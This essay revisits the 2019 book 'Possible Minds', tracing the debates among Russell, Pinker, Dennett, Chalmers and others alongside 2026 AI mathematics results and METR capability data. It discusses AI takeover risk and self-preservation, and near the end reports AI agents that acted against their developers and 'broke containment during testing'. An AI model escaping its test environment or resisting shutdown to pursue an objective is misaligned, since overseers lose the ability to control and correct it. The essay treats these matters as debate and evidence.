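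Russell's example was social media, where he said simple algorithms for choosing what billions of people read had learned to manipulate them to get more clicks. He had once argued about this with Yann LeCun, Facebook's director of AI research, who said that only someone extremely stupid would put a wrong objective into a powerful system and deploy it worldwide. Russell offered click-through, the rate at which people click on what they see, as an example. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped using it years ago. When Russell asked why, LeCun said it was the wrong objective. The story shows that a sophisticated company did what Pinker thought no sensible engineer would do, then noticed the fault and changed the objective, as Pinker expected, but only after worldwide use.

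Russell agreed that intelligence isn't a single quantity, but thought this gave little comfort. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, yet they survive only because humans allow it. He suggested thinking of general ability as what remains when researchers remove the restrictions of a game such as Go. In Go, the whole board is visible, the rules are known, and there are a couple of hundred legal moves. In the real world, much is hidden, the rules have to be learned, and a plan can last for years. Progress on each of these difficulties would bring a machine closer to superhuman decisions outside games. Russell admitted that this needed major breakthroughs. He was more cautious than most experts about the date and expected superintelligence by the end of the century.

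Pinker also denied that intelligent systems must protect themselves. His examples were an iPhone, which does nothing to save itself when its owner drops it in a toilet, and a bee, which dies when it stings because evolution shaped it to protect the colony. The iPhone is a weak example because a phone does not plan. The bee fits Russell's view fairly well, because Russell thought a machine would preserve itself only when doing so served its objective. A machine that could achieve its objective by shutting down would have no reason to resist.

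Russell and Pinker were closer in their forecasts than in their arguments. Russell did not think it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because he expected early warnings that would lead people to fix the problem or restrict further development. But he thought people would do so only if they talked about how such systems could fail, as nuclear engineers do. Pinker feared that talk of extinction would draw attention away from climate change, pandemics and nuclear war. If even a tiny chance of extinction justified concern, he said, people would have to prepare for toxic killer gerbils. Russell replied that they should worry about the gerbils if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to breed them.

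### Dennett's tools and Chalmers's doubts

Dennett proposed avoiding the problem by not building artificial agents at all. In his chapter, which Wired published as *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* (2019), he argued for something more like an oracle, with no conscience and no fear of death. He thought conscious AI, like a bridge across the Atlantic, was possible in principle but not worth building.

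Dennett debated this with the philosopher David Chalmers in Brooklyn on March 9, 2019. In the transcript, *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman 2019), he said he wanted "intelligent tools, not artificial colleagues", because a colleague can take moral responsibility for a decision and he thought AI was nowhere near being able to do so. He also objected to giving machines humanlike voices and manners, which he called false advertising. One of his teaching assistants had screamed "It's alive!" when she shook the hand of Cog, a robot he had worked on at MIT, because its arm moved so smoothly, even though it was clamped to a bench.

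As in 2015, Dennett was more worried about dependence than about superintelligence. His new example was satellite navigation, which leaves people unable to read maps. Brockman read the audience a passage in which Wiener had made a similar point, warning that the future would not be "a comfortable hammock" with robot slaves to wait on us.

Chalmers called Dennett's plan a beautiful vision but doubted that people would keep to it. A navigation program gives directions for a human to follow, but Tesla had already added a button that let the car follow them itself on freeways. Chalmers expected the same change in finance and war, where requiring a person to approve each step would slow the machine down. He was also skeptical of voluntary rules. When he asked an audience at the West Point military academy whether to prevent superintelligence, they said no, because they preferred an American one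 to a Chinese one.

Dennett said that if Chalmers was right, "we're in for a very bad future indeed". Dennett may still be right to want tools, but competition means that somebody would have to enforce that choice, and he did not explain how.

Russell sent the debate a question about whether there was a middle ground between tools and conscious beings. He had in mind programs like AlphaGo that pursue goals very competently without being conscious. Dennett agreed that very intelligent systems could lack consciousness. Chalmers added that human safety depends on whether a system has goals and the power to achieve them. On this view, leaving consciousness out of a machine would not make it safe.

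### Hillis and Brooks on the present

W. Daniel Hillis, the computer designer, argued that superintelligences with the wrong goals already exist in the form of corporations and nation states, which combine people with technology and can do things no individual can. He made an early version of the argument in his answer to the 2015 Annual Question. In his talk at the Morris conference, published as *Emergences* (2019), he said that such organizations develop goals that nobody chose and that may not match those of their founders, owners, employees or customers.

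Hillis thought computers had made these organizations stronger. A clerk could once ignore a cruel or senseless company rule, but now the rule is often built into software that the clerk cannot override. Large companies can also follow the details of legislation more closely than any citizen, which helps them influence governments and gather more resources. Hillis thought people should learn to control corporations before designing laws for imaginary robots.

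To explain why nobody fully controls them, he cited the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's principle that a controller needs at least as many possible states as the thing it controls. The principle limits detailed control more than it limits simple intervention. For example, a court can break up a company without understanding everything it does.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik objected that people became healthier and safer, on average, as corporations and modern states grew. She saw no principle that would make the goals of corporations conflict with those of individuals. Hillis replied that it depended on the balance of power, which he thought technology was shifting toward corporations. Russell later used Hillis's argument against Pinker, saying that the fossil fuel industry had pursued profit at the expense of the climate and had outwitted everyone else. Pinker's simpler explanation was that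 people like energy and nobody had made them pay for the damage. Both explanations involve an objective that leaves out damage to the climate. But a corporation consists of people who can testify, resign or go to prison, so methods that restrain it might not work on a machine.

Brooks had dismissed the fear of malevolent AI in 2014, but he was concerned about existing machines. In his chapter, "The Inhuman Mess Our Machines Have Gotten Us Into", he wrote that the present situation was more complex than Wiener had foreseen, and he worried that it was "more pernicious than even his worst imagined fears". At the Morris conference he gave an example from his own profession, saying that Google and Facebook were hiring leading academics and giving them great intellectual freedom, partly to attract less senior researchers whose work the companies could direct more easily.

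## How have the book's arguments fared since 2019?

Most reviewers liked *Possible Minds*. Kirkus told readers they would not find a better introduction to AI, in a review that Brockman quotes on Edge's page for the book. The more critical reviewers complained that the authors agreed on little and had left things out.

### The critical reviews

The journalist Kelsey Piper reviewed the book for Vox in March 2019, together with *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), a similar collection by the futurist Martin Ford. In an extract published as Edge's *How will AI change our lives?* (2019), she says the contributors left her "intrigued, fascinated, and alarmed in turn". Mind Matters' *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) quotes her main objection, that the experts agreed on which questions mattered but on almost nothing else, even basic definitions. In surveys, experts' estimates of when general AI will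 arrive range from 20 years to two centuries away. Piper used Brockman's parable of the blind men and the elephant to criticize his contributors. She thought they were at best the blind men, and at worst were walking into "a deadly mistake" because they did not treat their colleagues' very different expectations as a warning.

Disagreement of this kind means that many of the experts had to be wrong about the date. That is a reason to prepare for the early dates as well as the late ones, but it doesn't show that AI is dangerous.

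Indrė Žliobaitė's review in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that August was about energy. The geneticist George Church had noted in his chapter that Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, needed 85,000 watts, about 4,250 times the 20 or so that a human brain uses. But watts measure the rate of energy use, so a program that draws 4,250 times as much power as a brain and finishes the same job 4,250 times sooner uses the same total energy.

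The harshest review, *Why Technologists Fail to Think of Moderation as a Virtue* (Selinger, 2019), appeared in the *Los Angeles Review of Books*. Selinger, a philosopher, regretted that Brockman had not made political economy a priority when choosing contributors. He argued that companies and governments would shape how AI enters people's lives long before anyone faced a machine beyond human control, if anyone ever did. He also disliked the choice of Stephen Wolfram, who runs a software company, for the last chapter. Wolfram expects people to go along with most of what AIs suggest, and Selinger thought the big technology companies would love that.

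Selinger was also unconvinced by Pinker's point that democracies could have put a camera in every bedroom but had not. He cited a report by Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union on software that analyzes video from existing cameras. An ordinary camera records footage that a person must look through later, but this software can monitor every camera at once and alert the police as something happens. Surveillance could therefore grow sharply even if laws and norms stay the same, which Pinker's historical comparisons don't rule out. Selinger wanted more bans on facial recognition like those in San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville. Those bans also fit Pinker's view, since they show an open society restricting a technology.

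Selinger's charge that the book neglects corporate power is only partly fair. He does not mention Hillis's chapter on corporations and states. He does quote Brooks on the "legal mumbo jumbo" companies use to get users to give up their privacy, and Tallinn's remark that big corporations are "nonhuman machines that pursue their own interests". He complains that Tallinn's remark led to no realistic plan for limiting corporate power. That is a reasonable criticism of the whole book, whose 25 authors include several physicists, an art historian and a curator, but no economist, lawyer or political scientist.

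He took another argument from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. Elon Musk had imagined an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the planet with strawberry fields. Chiang replied that this AI does what every technology start-up wishes it could do, and that technologists fear it because they recognize their own attitude in it. Chiang's argument may explain why some executives find the story convincing, but it is not evidence about what an AI would do.

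The fear is also common among people who don't run companies. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Chiang's explanation does not fit most of them, though they could all be mistaken.

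### Kahneman's warning

Over Thanksgiving 2019, Edge released more than ten hours of recordings from the Morris conference, along with a 77,500-word transcript. Many of the fifteen talks listed in Edge's *The Possible Minds Conference* were about minds and knowledge in general. Brooks asked whether treating animals as computers had led researchers to a dead end, and the novelist Ian McEwan imagined how a conscious robot would cope with the way people actually behave.

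Tom Griffiths, who studies human and machine learning, addressed value alignment more directly. He imagined a superintelligent machine trying to infer what people want from what they do. A machine that concluded people did not want a cure for cancer because they had not found one would be badly wrong. Griffiths argued that the machine must therefore understand people's limits as well as their choices. Any machine that learns preferences by watching people, as Russell proposed, would face this difficulty.

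Kahneman's written comment to the conference is useful for judging the book. He was puzzled by how often people said what AI "is" and what it "cannot do". He thought such statements were trivial if they were about the present and undefended if about the next 30 years or so. His teacher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had said in the 1950s that computers would never understand language, and immediately explained that "never" meant at least 50 years.

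Kahneman also recalled that two brilliant people had brought about an "AI winter", a slump in research funding, by proving limits on what a one-layer perceptron, a simple artificial neural network, could do. The proof was correct, but networks with more layers do not have the same limits.

By this standard, someone who says AI cannot do something has to explain why the limit will last. The physicist Frank Wilczek did well by it, writing in the book that natural intelligence still had substantial advantages over artificial intelligence but that they appeared transient. In *What AI Is Still Far From Figuring Out*, a column about the book, Gopnik (2019) thought it unlikely that AI would bring either immortality or the end of the world, "at least in the near future". That qualification makes her claim modest enough to have survived so far. Brendan Dixon, a software engineer whom Mind Matters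 quotes alongside Piper, did give a reason to expect a limit. He said recent gains had come from applying more data and computing power to old ideas, and that this method was close to exhausted.

### Abstract reasoning and the proofs of 2026

In his chapter, Pinker wrote that current AI systems worked only on problems with well-defined inputs and outputs, huge sets of training examples, an immediate and precise measure of success, an unchanging environment, and no need for "stepwise, hierarchical, or abstract reasoning". He called each system an idiot savant, with little ability to move to problems it was not set up to solve. He was describing AI in 2019, but he gave these limits as a reason to doubt a sudden AI takeover, so his argument depended on them lasting for some time.

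The limit on abstract reasoning did not last. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results from an unreleased model. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote on his blog that OpenAI had tried the model on about 4,000 open problems, so it solved almost one in ten. Each solution took about three hours of heavy computing. The model was OpenAI's latest internal one and was not built specially for these problems, which also counts against Pinker's description of AI systems as idiot savants.

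One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot had proposed. The conjecture is about large systems of equations such as *x*₁ − *x*₂ = 3, where the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number *p*, as hours do on a clock. Suppose some choice of values satisfies 99 percent of the equations. According to the conjecture, finding values that satisfy even 1 percent of them is NP-hard. This means a fast method for finding them would also give fast methods for a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

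Pinker's point that experiments take time, however fast a machine computes, still holds. Mathematicians can prove a theorem without an experiment, so AI's success in mathematics does not show that it can avoid this limit.

The Unique Games proof also shows why comparing watts can mislead. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. Over those 17 years, a 20-watt brain uses about 3,000 kilowatt-hours, as much as a machine drawing about a megawatt for three hours, not counting the energy used to train the model and on its failed attempts.

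### Can people understand the proofs?

In a passage that Selinger quotes, the biologist Venki Ramakrishnan raised a different worry about mathematics, that a computer might produce a theorem "whose proof, or even whose statement, no human can understand". People already understood the statement of the Unique Games Conjecture, but hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs when OpenAI released its results, according to Aaronson. Moshkovitz could not read the Unique Games paper without help from AI and called part of it "alien craziness".

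By October 30 she had studied the proof closely with Khot, several other specialists and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and had given two talks on it in Berkeley. She could explain its main new idea, a code she calls "Hadamard with a noise test", and point to parts that might be useful elsewhere.

Researchers made sense of another result even faster. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem with *n* variables, grows at least as fast as 2^(*cn*) for some constant *c* greater than zero. In late October an OpenAI model found a method whose running time grows roughly like exp(*n*/√log *n*). Because √log *n* grows with *n*, the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any fixed *c* greater than zero, which refutes the hypothesis. The improvement comes very slowly. If we ignore constants, the exponent falls to a tenth of *n* only when *n* is more than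 10^43. Lance Fortnow, who co-wrote Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), reported in his post on the refutation in the blog *Computational Complexity* that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days.

So far, these cases do not support Ramakrishnan's fear. But they are favorable cases, because famous problems attract experts willing to spend weeks on a badly written proof. Experts may take much longer to get to the hundreds of less famous results. Checking also matters because OpenAI's release included a claimed advance on the Hodge conjecture that had a sign error, and not every result came with a Lean proof.

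The companies also affect how quickly people understand such work. OpenAI published its results without a clear explanation, and specialists raced to provide one. When a model from its rival Anthropic supplied the crucial idea for faster solutions to two other classic problems, Anthropic paid the computer scientists Virginia Williams and Josh Alman to write up the work with an explanation and announce it. Aaronson pointed out that this lets a private company choose which mathematicians speak for the AI. Selinger had wanted the book to discuss this kind of corporate power.

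In his chapter, the computer scientist Judea Pearl wrote that deep learning usually gives the right results, but that when it fails, "you don't have a clue about what went wrong". Mathematicians can tolerate this because they can check a proof with software such as Lean without knowing how the model found it, but a bank that uses a model to decide who gets a loan has no equivalent software for checking whether the decision was fair.

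### How far has AI come?

Pinker's condition about an immediate and precise measure of success has held up better than his condition about abstract reasoning. The evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reports their "time horizon". *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) explains this as how long people take to do the software tasks that a model has a 50 percent chance of solving. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, though it may finish them much sooner.

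The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR's November 20 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimated that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

Models did worse on work that calls for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have improved AI at code and mathematics by rewarding it for correct answers, which a computer can check. Such rewards are harder to give when success is vague or takes years to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction.

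The horizon itself also warrants caution. Fithian reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but recent models are well past that range.

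Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that the benchmark reflects ordinary work. He compared estimates based on METR's chart with internal data on AI's performance at OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the estimated length was 33 times the length in OpenAI's data and 41 times the length in Google's. If he is right, an AI that can do a day's work on a test may manage only a much shorter job in an office.

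Several contributors to the book put AGI two to four decades away, between about 2039 and 2059. It is too early to judge those forecasts. METR's trend favors the earlier dates, but Naam's figures suggest that benchmarks alone could make those dates look more certain than they are. But Dixon was wrong to think in 2019 that adding data and computing power had almost reached its limits.

### Pinker's argument with Alexander

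Pinker has continued to argue that most fears of extinction are misplaced. In September 2026 Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He also called most scenarios of AI doom "preposterous", including one in which a machine turns people's bodies into paperclips.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied with a list of Pinker's predictions. In 2022 they had argued about language models that could not say how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two. By Alexander's account, Pinker guessed that larger models would not overcome such failures, but GPT-4 did. In 2023 Pinker noted that chatbots failed to infer that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said, "I doubt it will improve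 exponentially". The first forecast was wrong, and METR's figures are evidence against the second.

Alexander also answered Pinker's view of intelligence as a contraption of gadgets by arguing that AI abilities tend to improve together. The models best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training in those skills. This is good evidence that AI can become more broadly capable, but it does not show that every ability will pass the human level at the same time. METR's results on judgment suggest that some lag well behind.

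In November, Pinker (2026) answered with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which begins with "AI 2027", a scenario Alexander coauthored in which an AI cures most diseases, ends poverty and then kills almost everyone in mid-2030. Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker calls such numbers "moods with decimal points", a phrase Robbins (2026) quotes in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*.

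Neither side's forecast meets the rules for forecasters that Tetlock taught at Edge's 2015 master class. Pinker points out that Alexander's probability has no date, so nobody can score it, but Pinker's own "preposterous" has neither a date nor a probability. Robbins noticed that the two men are closer on policy, since both consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it.

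### Motives and institutions

Better mathematics does not show what a machine would try to do, so Pinker and Russell's argument about motives has outlasted the forecasts. In 2019 Pinker could still write that no program had "made a move toward taking over the lab". In safety tests during 2025 and 2026, some AI agents acted against their developers' intentions. *Some of All Fears* (Sharp, 2026) mentions OpenAI agents that "broke containment during testing".

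An agent may leave its test environment because doing so helps with its task, as Russell's argument would lead us to expect. It need not have the lust for power that Pinker ridiculed. Pinker can say that engineers test machines to find such faults before they do serious harm, but he can no longer cite the lack of any example.

The argument about institutions has brought together some contributors who disagreed in the book. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers, including Pinker, Pearl and Tegmark, accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026).

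The three signatures show agreement about one company's conduct, but not that Pinker now shares Tegmark's fear of superintelligence. In his November essay, published five days after the statement, Pinker is clearly still skeptical of AI doom. People who want AI to advance faster also signed. A person can distrust a company's promises because its product might kill everyone, or because companies often break promises when money is at stake. The second reason is close to what Hillis and Brooks wrote in 2019, and it doesn't depend on whether or when anyone builds a superintelligence.
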